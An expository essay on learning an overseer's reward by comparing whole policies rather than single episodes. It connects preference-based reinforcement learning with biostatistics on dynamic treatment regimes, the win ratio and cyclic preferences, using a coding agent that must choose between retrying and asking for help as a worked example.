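# Learning what overseers want by comparing whole policies instead of single episodes

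## Policies, trajectories and treatment regimes

Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, uses people's behaviour and stated preferences to try to infer the goal an AI system should pursue. In much of this work, a person compares two pieces of the system's behaviour and says which is better. The pieces are usually single episodes or short stretches of them, but they can also be whole policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation that may arise. Biostatisticians have studied such rules for a quarter of a century, because a doctor treating a long illness has to choose a treatment again at every visit and wants to know which rule for choosing leaves patients best off.

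A coding agent is a program that edits software on its own and runs tests to check its edits. When its first attempt to fix a bug fails, it can try again or ask a person for help. An overseer who wants to teach it which to do could compare two runs, one with a retry and one with a request for help, and pick the better run. The overseer could instead compare two rules, "after a failure, retry" and "after a failure, ask", and pick the one the agent should follow from now on. The two comparisons can give different answers. If the retry happened to work, that run looks better because the bug is gone and nobody lost any time. But always retrying may still be a bad rule if one retry in five does damage that takes a day to undo.

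### The basic definitions

The agent's *state* is the situation it faces at a given moment, which here consists of the code, the bug report and the test results so far. An *action* is what it does next. A *policy* specifies which action to take in every state, or the probability of taking each action. "After a failure, ask" is, strictly speaking, only part of a policy, because a full policy also covers what to do when the first attempt succeeds or the tests won't run. Someone who compares two such parts is assuming that the rest of the policy is the same in both cases.

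A *trajectory* is the record of one episode, with the states and actions in order. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as $\omega = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, s_{H+1})$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Which trajectories a policy produces depends on the *transition probabilities*, written $p$: the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. How often a retry fixes the bug is a fact of this kind. How good a trajectory is depends on the *reward function* $r$, which attaches a number to each action in each state. Adding those numbers up along one trajectory gives its *return*:

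$$G(\omega; r) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)$$

The *value* of a policy $\pi$, which many authors call its expected return, is the average return over all the trajectories it would produce, with each trajectory counting in proportion to its probability:

$$J^{\pi}(r; p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

An example with invented numbers shows how a policy's value can differ from the return of a single trajectory. Suppose a working fix adds 10 to the return, interrupting a person subtracts 3, and a retry that goes wrong leaves the episode with a return of −20. The first attempt works on half of all tasks. On the other half, a retry works four times in five and does damage the fifth time, while asking always leads to a working fix. The retry rule then has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) = 7, and the asking rule has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10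 − 3) = 8.5. Asking is better on average, but the two rules lead to the same behaviour on half of the tasks, and where they differ, four retries in five end with a higher return than asking would have. A single trajectory shows only what the policy did in the situations that came up, and its return depends partly on chance.

In reward learning, the learner has to infer values such as the 10, the 3 and the −20 from the overseer's answers, because nobody supplies them directly. The overseer may not have such values in mind.

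### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the three-step procedure that later work often takes as its starting point.

1. Collect pairs. The current policy acts, the program picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories, and a person says which segment of each pair is better. The person may also call a tie, or declare the two impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
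2. Fit a reward function to the answers, so that the segments people preferred tend to have the higher total.
3. Optimize the policy. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward.

The changed policy behaves differently, which produces new pairs to compare, and the loop repeats. In the 2017 system, all three steps ran at the same time.

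The second step needs some assumption about how a person's answers relate to the hidden rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in scores. For two trajectories the scores are the returns:

$$P(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2) = \frac{e^{G(\omega^1; r)}}{e^{G(\omega^1; r)} + e^{G(\omega^2; r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(G(\omega^1; r) - G(\omega^2; r)\right)}}$$

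Here $\omega^1 \succ \omega^2$ means that the person prefers the first trajectory. If the two returns are equal, the probability is one half. If the first return is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. If it is higher by 3, as a successful retry is over asking in the example, the probability is about 95%. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The size of the rewards matters as well as their order, because doubling all of them describes a judge who makes fewer mistakes. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula because people sometimes press the wrong button however much the returns differ. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, with both options equally likely, which keeps every predicted preference at or below 95%.

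Developers of large language models use much the same procedure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline: train the model to imitate good human-written answers, fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the policy with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. The prompt serves as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so a trajectory is just one reply. The policy is still much larger than a reply, since it covers every prompt a user might type.

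### Treatment regimes and the trials that compare them

A *dynamic treatment regime* is a rule, or a sequence of rules, that sets each patient's next treatment based on that patient's history. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) lists dynamic treatment policies, adaptive interventions and adaptive treatment strategies as other names for it in the medical literature.

Researchers can compare regimes with a *sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*, or SMART, in which at least some participants are randomly assigned again at one or more later decision points. *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes* (Ellison, El Zein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 16-week SMART. 83 adults were first randomly assigned to one of two calorie-restricted diets, with carbohydrate supplying about 35% or about 50% of energy. Participants who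 had lost at least 2.5% of their weight after four weeks continued as before. The other 46 kept their diet and were randomly assigned again, 22 to counselling on eating within an eight-hour window and 24 to counselling on taking more exercise.

As with the coding agent, the decision involves a first attempt, a check on whether it worked, and a choice of what to do if it didn't. Two diets and two follow-ups make four *embedded regimes*, the regimes that the design allows researchers to compare. One regime starts the patient on the higher-carbohydrate diet and adds exercise counselling if the patient has lost less than 2.5% by week four. A patient who does well on that diet has followed two of the four regimes, because those two differ only in what happens to patients who do badly. Analysts need to account for this overlap when they weight the records.

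Ellison and colleagues had expected the lower-carbohydrate diet with exercise as its back-up to do best. Weight loss differed by only 0.15 kg between the diets (95% confidence interval −1.86 to 2.16 kg). Among the 46 people in the second draw, the kind of counselling made no detectable difference, but with so few people the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

A trial can also compare different criteria for deciding that a treatment has failed. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a study of the drug naltrexone for heavy drinking. The study first randomly assigned each patient a criterion for failure, either two or five heavy drinking days within the first eight weeks. Later randomizations chose between two options for patients who had failed by their assigned criterion and between two for those who had not. Together,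 these choices make eight embedded regimes. The coding agent also needs a criterion for when an attempt has failed, which might be one failing test or an hour without progress.

The vocabularies of the two fields line up like this:

| Biostatistics | Reinforcement learning | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history so far | State | Bug report, code, earlier attempts and test results |
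| Treatment | Action | Retry, or ask for help |
| Dynamic treatment regime | Policy | "After a failure, ask", with the rest of the rule |
| Course of one patient | Trajectory | Record of one task from start to finish |
| Final outcome | Return | Worth of the result, less the costs on the way |
| Mean outcome if everyone followed the regime | Value | Average of that over all tasks |

Some biostatisticians have adopted terms from reinforcement learning. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026), a paper on estimating good regimes, calls patients' records trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that the two fields' frameworks match under certain conditions. The state has to be the patient's entire recorded history, because a regime may use any part of it. The latest reading alone would be enough only if nothing earlier mattered once the doctor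 knew it. The whole reward has to arrive at the end, as the final outcome, with no discount for delay. Costs along the way are allowed if the final outcome includes them. Estimating a regime's value from the records of patients whose doctors followed some other rule requires further assumptions about how those doctors chose treatments. The survey checks the match on a small two-stage problem in which every probability is known. The biostatisticians' backward calculation, their direct formula for a regime's value and the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm all give 3.5820 for the best rule.

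Even where their terms correspond, treatment studies and reward learning can differ in whether the goal is known. Ellison and colleagues knew before they began that more weight loss was better, and they could measure it with scales, so they only had to find out which regime would produce it. A reward learner also has to find out what counts as better, by asking. Medicine faces some of this difficulty too when an outcome has several aspects. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite an earlier treatment study that assigned a patient's death a reward of −60, and it is hard to see why the figure should be −60 rather than −600.

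### How the two lines of work developed

Artman and colleagues credit the idea of a dynamic treatment regime to work by the statistician Susan Murphy from 2001 onwards and by the epidemiologist James Robins from 2004. Murphy's 2003 paper took its motivating example from Fast Track, an American programme for children with behavioural problems. A counsellor scored each family's functioning at the end of every school semester, and the score determined the number of home visits in the next one. The team did not want to give every family the most visits, because they feared making families dependent, labelling them or driving them away. They therefore needed to know which rule for turning scores into visits would help the children most. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a 2026 review, still starts from Murphy's formulation when it discusses when to continue, stop or switch a cancer drug.

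Machine learning from preferences began at almost the same level, with comparisons of whole policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern field to two groups that arrived at the idea independently in 2011. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described its method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot carried out a candidate policy, and an expert ranked it against the policies the robot had shown before. A program learned from the rankings how to score policies, then used the scores to find the next candidate. The group tested the method on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to move in step. They aimed for at most a couple of hundred rankings, and a follow-up the next year, *APRIL*, reduced the number to a couple of dozen.

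In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one to two seconds instead of judging whole trajectories, as Akrour's experts had. They needed thousands of answers, and they estimated that whole trajectories would have taken about ten times as much human time per answer. People answered the average question in three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes comparisons of segments as more common than comparisons of full trajectories. Its own experiments use full trajectories, which makes it harder to tell which part of an episode led to the preference.

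Lazzati and Metelli reintroduced the comparison of whole policies in 2025, when they listed "policy comparison" among the formal types of feedback and marked it as new. In their example, a judge watches videos of several runs by each of two drivers and says who drives better. The learner tries to infer the judge's reward function, not the drivers'. Mathematically, the values of the two policies replace the returns of two trajectories, including in the Bradley-Terry formula.

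In Akrour's earlier work, an expert ranked policies, and Fürnkranz and colleagues described that work as learning from preferences over policies. But the expert saw only one demonstration of each policy, so in practice the ranking was based on single runs, and the program learned to score policies from a summary of each run. Lazzati and Metelli added the idea of treating a judgement between two policies as a statement about their average returns, and so as evidence about the underlying reward. Kaufmann and colleagues' table of ten feedback types, which range from trajectory comparisons to corrections and natural language, does not include this kind of judgement.

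### Four questions about comparing policies

Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a small simulated road, with computer-generated judgements. Four questions remain about how policy comparison would work with real overseers. The evidence has to come from theory, other simulations and medicine's long experience with treatment regimes, and some of these are better guides than others.

An overseer who calls one policy better than another may mean that it has a higher average return, or that its runs win more often when compared one-on-one with the other policy's runs. In the coding example, the asking rule has the higher average, but the retry rule wins more often. The comparison also depends on whether the overseer sees a set of runs, a summary of them, or a one-sentence statement of the rule.

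Even with unlimited comparisons, several different reward functions may fit every answer. A proof is needed to determine whether judgements about policies rule out more of these functions than judgements about runs do.

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips because human time was scarce. Judging a policy from a set of runs takes more watching per answer, and luck can still mislead the judge if the set is small. But one good answer about a policy might be worth a great many about clips.

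These comparisons can be biased when the difficulty of a case affects the choice of action. Suppose the agent used the retry rule mostly on easy bugs and asked for help mostly on hard ones. The retry runs would look better even if the rule itself were no better. In Fast Track the bias ran the other way. The families already in the most difficulty got the most home visits, so a plain comparison of outcomes would have made the visits look harmful.

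## What it means for one policy to be better than another

Of the two things an overseer may mean by "better", a higher value and more frequent wins, the second still needs an exact definition. It rests on the *win probability*, the chance that a random run of one policy is better than a random run of the other. With a tie counting as half a win, it is

$$W(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(\omega^1 \sim \omega^2)$$

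where $\omega^1$ is a random trajectory from $\pi_1$, $\omega^2$ is one from $\pi_2$, and $\sim$ stands for a tie. On this reading, $\pi_1$ is the better policy if $W$ is above one half. Both readings judge a policy by its separate runs, so neither covers a wish that the runs be varied, or consistent with one another.

The coding agent's retry rule has a lower value than its asking rule but a higher win probability. The retry rule gets a return of 10 in nine runs out of ten and −20 in the tenth, so its value is 7. The asking rule gets 10 half the time and 7 the other half, so its value is 8.5. In a random pair of runs, one from each rule, the retry run is ahead 45% of the time, tied 45% of the time, and behind 10% of the time. Counting ties as half, its win probability is 0.675. If a bad retry led to a return of −200 instead of −20, the retry rule's value would fall to −11, but its win probability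 would still be 0.675.

The two readings agree when both policies' returns have symmetric distributions, such as bell curves. Demler and Demler (2023) prove in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* that the one with the higher centre then wins more than half the time, however much their spreads differ. The readings also agree if one policy's returns have the same distribution as the other's, shifted upwards, or if each policy has only one possible return. They can disagree only if at least one distribution is lopsided, as it is for an agent that nearly always does well but occasionally does a great deal of harm.

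### A rare large payoff

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) gives an example in which the lopsidedness comes from a rare success. An agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of $D$ with probability $1/D$ and $1 - \varepsilon$ otherwise. Action 2 always gives 1. With $D = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, action 1 gives 10 one time in ten and 0.9 the rest of the time. Its average reward is 1.81, so it is much better than action 2. But a judge who sees one episode of each, and never makes a mistake, will prefer action 1 only when its reward is 10, which happens 10% of the time.

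Suppose the judge sees $M$ episodes of each action and says which set has the higher average. A single payoff of 10 is enough to lift the average for action 1 above 1, as long as $M$ is below 91. Action 1 therefore wins unless all $M$ of its episodes miss, and its chance of winning is $1 - 0.9^M$:

| Episodes per side ($M$) | Chance that action 1 wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
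| 7 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

Seven is the smallest batch size at which the better action wins more often than it loses. The coding agent also needs seven runs per side. One retry run in ten ends in disaster, and with up to nine runs per side, a single disaster pulls the retry average below the asking average. The asking rule's chance of winning with $M$ runs per side is therefore again $1 - 0.9^M$, which first exceeds one half at seven runs.

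A large enough batch always puts this right. Zhang and colleagues prove that the action with the highest value wins more than half of the comparisons whenever

$$M \geq \frac{8D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $D$ is now the largest possible return and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. The argument is short. Pair off the episodes of the two actions. Each difference in return lies between $-D$ and $D$, and on average it is at least $\Delta$ in favour of the better action. For the wrong batch to win, the average of $M$ such differences has to fall short of its expected value by $\Delta$ or more. A standard inequality puts the probability of that at no more than $e^{-M\Delta^2/2D^2}$, which is below 2% at the stated batch size.

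In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.81, and the formula gives 1,220 episodes per side when seven would be enough. Part of the excess comes from aiming for 2% when anything under 50% would do; the same inequality gets below 50% at 212 episodes. The rest comes from guaranteeing the result for every possible distribution of returns. The lemma is more useful for showing how the batch size scales. Halving the gap in value quadruples the required batch size, and so does doubling the range of returns.

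Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation on a slightly larger version of the example, with $D = 10$ and two copies of the starting state. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it compares the actions in pairs, using a batch of $M$ episodes for each action, until one action has clearly won more than half of its comparisons with every other. An error-free program judged the comparisons. The algorithm chose the wrong policy with batches of two and four episodes, and the right one with larger batches. Among the larger batches, increasing the size at first reduced the total number of episodes needed, because the answers became more one-sided. Beyond a certain size the total rose again, because each comparison used more episodes.

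Asking more questions would not have fixed the runs with small batches. The algorithm had correctly learned that the better action wins only 19% or 34% of comparisons at those batch sizes. It failed because it treated the action that won most comparisons as the better one.

### Counting wins loses their size

A judge who sees only single episodes can still supply what is needed to find the better action, if the learner does something other than count. Suppose the judge makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes. An episode that pays 10 beats one that pays 1 almost every time. An episode that pays 0.9 loses to one that pays 1 only about 52.5% of the time, because the two are so close. The better action then wins

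$$0.1 \times 0.9999 + 0.9 \times 0.475 \approx 0.53$$

of single comparisons, so even a simple count would now pick it, by a narrow margin.

A fitted reward model does better than that. It uses how often the judge prefers each outcome in each kind of pair to estimate that the large payoff is worth 9 more than the sure thing and the small payoff 0.1 less. Weighting these by how often they occur gives $0.1 \times 9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.81$, the true gap in value. The estimate of 9 can be far off without changing the ranking. Action 1 comes out ahead as long as the estimate is above 0.9, which corresponds to a judge who prefers the large payoff to the sure thing in more than 71% of comparisons.

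Even with this noise, counting wins does not always identify the better action. Suppose action 1 paid 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while action 2 always paid 0.5. Action 1 would have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, but under the same noise it would win only about 44% of single comparisons. A reward model could still recover the averages, but this depends on the judge's mistakes having the assumed form. From a judge who never errs, the model would learn the order of the payoffs but not the distances between them, so a rare payoff of 10 would look the same as a rare payoff of 1.1.

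Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, met the same problem when they tried to prove that a learner could find the best policy from comparisons of trajectories. In their example, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the other always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the average and wins one comparison in ten. They identify two special cases in which win probability is a safe guide. In one of them nothing about the environment is random. In the other, the judge's chance of preferring a trajectory rises in a straight line with the difference in returns:

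$$P(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2) = \tfrac{1}{2} + C\left(G(\omega^1) - G(\omega^2)\right)$$

Averaging both sides over the trajectories of two policies turns the right-hand side into one half plus $C$ times the difference in their values, so the policy with the higher value wins more than half the time. This can fail under the Bradley-Terry model because its logistic curve flattens for large differences in return, so a policy that often loses by a little and occasionally wins by a lot can lose more than half the time even if its value is higher.

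For their general result, Xu and colleagues assume that a policy's margin of victory is at least proportional to its advantage in value. This rules out examples like their own. The assumption would hold if the judge compared the values of the two policies and made errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in Lazzati and Metelli's model of judgements about policies. It can fail if the judge compares single runs and someone else adds up the results.

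Some methods compare policies by adding up the results of comparisons between their runs. The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites one such method, a 2014 search algorithm by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and colleagues. An evolutionary procedure proposes candidate policies, and a "racing" procedure compares their runs until it is clear which candidates to keep. Because the racing procedure ranks policies by how often their runs win, it can keep a policy that has rare disasters.

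### The win ratio in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have used win probability for much longer, usually calling it the Mann-Whitney effect, after a test from 1947. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (Dobler, Schenk and Schmid, 2026) defines it for survival times as the chance that a random patient from one group outlives a random patient from the other.

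A recent relative, the *win ratio*, handles several kinds of outcome. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in trials for kidney disease. The analyst compares every treated patient with every patient in the control group. If one died earlier, the other wins. If death does not separate them, the analyst looks at whether either needed dialysis or a transplant, and if they are still tied, at how fast their kidney function declined. The win ratio is the number of pairs the treatment won divided by the number it lost. The method has some standing with regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved two drugs for cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, after trials that compared patients pair by pair.

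The win ratio ignores ties, but two related measures account for them. In *Who's Winning?*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2026) define all three. The *win odds* count each tie as half a win and half a loss before dividing wins by losses, and the *win difference* subtracts the share of pairs lost from the share won. If we treat the coding agent's runs as patients, the retry rule has a win ratio of 4.5, win odds of about 2.1 and a win difference of 0.35. Almost half of the pairs are tied, which is why the win ratio is so much higher than the win odds. All three measures favour the retry rule, although it is the policy with the lower value.

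A large win ratio need not mean a large benefit. Thomsen and colleagues take two bell curves whose averages differ by 1. The win ratio is 3.17 if each has a standard deviation of 1 and 1.76 if each has a standard deviation of 2, though the average benefit of the treatment is the same. Mixing different kinds of patient also lowers the win ratio. In another of their examples, a drug raises the outcome by 5 points in both a group of sicker patients and a group of healthier ones. The win ratio is 3.17 within each group but 2.18 for the two combined, because many pairs compare a sicker patient with a healthier one, and the drug has little effect on who wins. A coding agent that works on both easy and hard bugs would produce many similarly mismatched pairs.

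The analyst also has to decide what counts as one unit. Lee and colleagues construct a trial with four equally common types of hospital, which treat 1,000, 20, 200 and 20 patients. The treatment helps in the two larger types and harms in the two smaller ones. The win ratio is 2.24 when every pair of patients has equal weight and 0.88 when every pair of hospitals does. An average would also depend on the choice of unit here, because the treatment's effect varies with hospital size. But win statistics can depend on it even when only the patients' outcomes without treatment vary with size. For the coding agent, the choice would be between giving equal weight to each bug and giving equal weight to each project.

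### Better for most patients, or better in most pairs

"The treatment wins more than half the time" sounds like "the treatment is better for more than half of the patients". These are different claims, and they can point in opposite directions. Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after a 1992 paper by David Hand. Thomsen and colleagues illustrate it with three imaginary patients whose outcomes are known both with and without the treatment, higher being better:

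| Patient | With treatment | Without treatment | Better off with treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Average | 3 | 4 | |

Two of the three patients do better with the treatment. But if we compare each treated outcome with each untreated one, the treatment wins only three of the nine pairs and loses six, a win ratio of 0.5. The reversal is due to patient 1, whose treated outcome is worse than every untreated outcome and whose untreated outcome is better than every treated one. The average outcome is also worse with the treatment, so in this case win probability agrees with value, while the count of patients who benefit does not.

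*Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) shows that a treatment can help most patients and still lose most comparisons. Suppose a treatment seriously harms a share $\alpha$ of patients, who would have done best of all without it, and modestly benefits the rest. The treatment wins a random pair only if both patients come from the group that benefits, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^2$. When $\alpha$ is between about 29% and 50%, this probability is below one half, even though most patients would do better with the treatment.

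A trial cannot measure the first of these numbers, the share of patients who would be better off, even if it is perfectly randomized and has millions of patients. Many readers would want that number, but Even and Josse use coin flips to explain why it is out of reach. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. The treatment may do nothing, so that nobody benefits. A patient's result with the treatment may be unrelated to the result without it, in which case a quarter of patients recover only if treated and another quarter only if untreated. Or the treatment may cure exactly the half who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone else. The trial's data look the same in all three cases, because each patient gets only one of the two options and nobody sees the other outcome.

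The average effect escapes this problem. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two group averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, and each group average can be read off from one arm of the trial. No such identity exists for the probability that $Y(1)$ exceeds $Y(0)$, which depends on how the two outcomes go together within one person.

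Experts have confused the two claims in print. *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) quotes a textbook on the Mann-Whitney effect, which says a physician can conclude from a significant result that "most of his patients will be better off with the treatment". The paper also shows that when the outcome is either good or bad, the share of patients whom the treatment does not make worse differs from the corresponding share for random pairs by exactly the covariance between $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$, which a trial cannot measure.

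Comparing similar patients narrows the gap. Even and Josse propose pairing each treated patient with the most similar untreated one. In their example of four men whom the treatment helps and two women whom it harms, the treatment wins four of nine comparisons when everyone is compared with everyone, and two of three when men are compared only with men and women only with women. In their reanalysis of CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid in more than 12,000 patients with brain injuries, their version of the win ratio showed a statistically significant effect and the usual one did not. Matching still does not give the share of individuals who benefit unless the characteristics used for matching account for everything that links a patient's two outcomes. In the coin-flip example, which has no characteristics to match on, the method would give one quarter in all three cases.

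A developer, unlike a doctor, can return to the starting point by restoring the code to its earlier state, then have the agent attempt the same bug under both rules. With the invented numbers, the retry rule would do better on 40% of the tasks, equally well on 50% and worse on 10%. Comparing the rules on the same tasks therefore shows which one does better on more tasks, but that is still the rule with the lower value.

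### Policies that beat each other in a circle

Values are numbers, and numbers always line up in an order. Win probabilities need not. Thomsen and colleagues give three treatments with three equally likely outcomes each, which could just as well be the returns of three policies:

| | Possible outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairs, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine, so the win ratio in each comparison is 1.25. Replacing A's 9 with 100 would raise A's average to more than 35 but would not change any of these comparisons, so A would still lose to C.

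Such loops can only be made of fairly weak preferences. Demler and Demler collect the known limits for independent outcomes:

| Limit on a loop | Win probability | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|
| In a loop of three, at least one comparison is no stronger than | 0.618 | 1.62 |
| If two comparisons in a chain are both stronger than this, the third cannot close the loop | 0.707 | 2.41 |
| In a loop of any length, at least one comparison is no stronger than | 0.75 | 3.00 |

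If an overseer's preferred policy wins four out of five comparisons against each rival, the overseer therefore need not worry about cyclic preferences, though that policy may still have a lower value than a rival. The retry rule's win ratio of 4.5 is above every limit in the table.

Demler and Demler also report a loop in data from a real trial with 25,371 participants and four arms. Patients in arm A tended to outlive those in B, those in B outlived those in C, those in C outlived those in D, and those in D outlived those in A. The win ratios were all close to 1, and differences that small could easily form a loop by chance. Thomsen and colleagues add that loops can arise simply because researchers followed some patients for longer than others, so that different pairs cover different stretches of time. The mathematical examples are good evidence that loops can exist, but this trial is weaker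 evidence that they matter in practice.

Loops make it unclear which policy a learner should look for. Many algorithms that learn from comparisons assume there is a *Condorcet winner*, a term from voting theory for an option that beats every other option in more than half of their comparisons. The loop above has none, and Xu and colleagues prove that policies can form such loops even when the judge compares trajectories without error. In the example with $D = 10$ and small batches, the Condorcet winner is the wrong action. The lemma about large batches implies that the best action becomes the Condorcet winner when there are enough episodes on each side. If the judge compares values, as in Lazzati and Metelli's formulation, the policy with the highest value is the Condorcet winner by definition, provided no other policy ties with it.

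When there is no Condorcet winner, one option is to randomize among policies. A *von Neumann winner* is a random mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against any single policy. In the loop above, it picks A, B or C with equal probability. Xu and colleagues mention the idea but do not pursue it, because finding such a mixture usually requires handling an exponential number of policies.

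Since about 2023, researchers have applied this idea to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. They treat training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a reply to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its reply. The aim is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This approach can handle cyclic preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent, but it ignores how large each win is. If the judge compares single episodes and makes no mistakes, the equilibrium in the $D = 10$ example is to choose action 2 every time. Similarly, a language model would win the game if its replies were usually slightly better than its rival's but occasionally disastrous.

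### What speaks for win probability

To average outcomes, researchers need a meaningful number for each one, and sometimes they don't have it. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Ortholand, Lee and Bind, 2026) discusses trials in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Doctors score how well patients manage daily activities, but many patients die before the trial ends. A dead patient has no score, and any number entered in its place, like the −60 in the treatment study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, would largely determine the average. If researchers compare outcomes in pairs instead, they only have to agree that death is worse than any score.

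In the coding example, the asking rule has the higher value if a failed retry leaves the episode with a return below −5; otherwise the retry rule does. An overseer who can easily tell which of two runs went better may still not know whether the damage amounts to −4 or −40, and so can't tell which rule has the higher value.

Ranking outcomes also takes judgement. Ortholand and colleagues call it a strong assumption that death is the worst outcome, because some patients would reasonably choose a shorter life with less disability over a longer one with more. A strict order of importance can also give absurd results. Thomsen and colleagues imagine a trial in which every control patient dies slightly earlier than the treated patients, but every treated patient suffers a severe complication that no control patient has. The treatment is superior by the win ratio because of the small gain in survival.

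The other advantage of counting wins is that it is robust to outliers. One extreme result can dominate the average of a small batch. If the 100 in place of the 9 were a logging error, it would distort the average without changing the count of wins. But a rare, very large result may be a real feature of the policy, and then the count leaves out the most important thing about it.

The average is the right standard if the numbers measure how much each outcome matters to the overseer, with attitudes to risk already included, because that is what it means for a disaster to be worth −200 rather than −20. If they instead measure something convenient, like hours saved or points on a rating scale, an overseer may care about them in a way that an average does not capture, and could sensibly prefer the policy that usually does better. Reward learning usually aims for the first kind of number, so a learner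 that counts wins as though they were differences in value will prefer the wrong policy in just those cases where a rare outcome matters most.

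## Preferences that concern the whole pattern of behaviour

An overseer may have preferences about how a policy's runs relate to one another, which neither value nor win probability captures. For example, an overseer may want a story-writing program to vary its plots, or a loan program to treat two groups of applicants alike. An overseer may also accept occasional damage from a coding agent but want the rate to stay below some limit. The overseer cannot tell from a single story, loan decision or repair whether the program meets these preferences.

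### Comparing groups of answers

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If someone asks a language model for a random digit, 3 is no better an answer than 5. But ten answers that are all 7 are clearly worse than ten that are spread across the digits.

Their method changes direct preference optimization, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score. The score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

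$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Wang and colleagues replace the two answers with two groups of $k$ answers, and each score with the group's average:

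$$P(\mathcal{G}_w \succ \mathcal{G}_l) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat r(y_{w,i}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat r(y_{l,i})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\mathcal{G}_w$ is the preferred group and $\mathcal{G}_l$ the rejected one. They make the same change to a related method, identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed gap between the two scores.

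In the first experiment, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters learned to pick random whole numbers from a range. The training data included about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, with one group in each pair spread more evenly than the other. On 100 test prompts with direct preference optimization, the model trained on groups spread its answers more evenly than the one trained on single numbers 80% of the time. With the related method, it did so 95% of the time.

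The second experiment used an image generator that tended to draw people in a given occupation as the same gender and race. Wang and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two random images show people of different genders, which is at most 0.5. This chance was 0.110 before training, 0.283 after training on comparisons of single images and 0.353 after training on comparisons of groups of six. Fine-tuning without comparisons raised it to 0.318, so much of the improvement probably came from the balanced training images.

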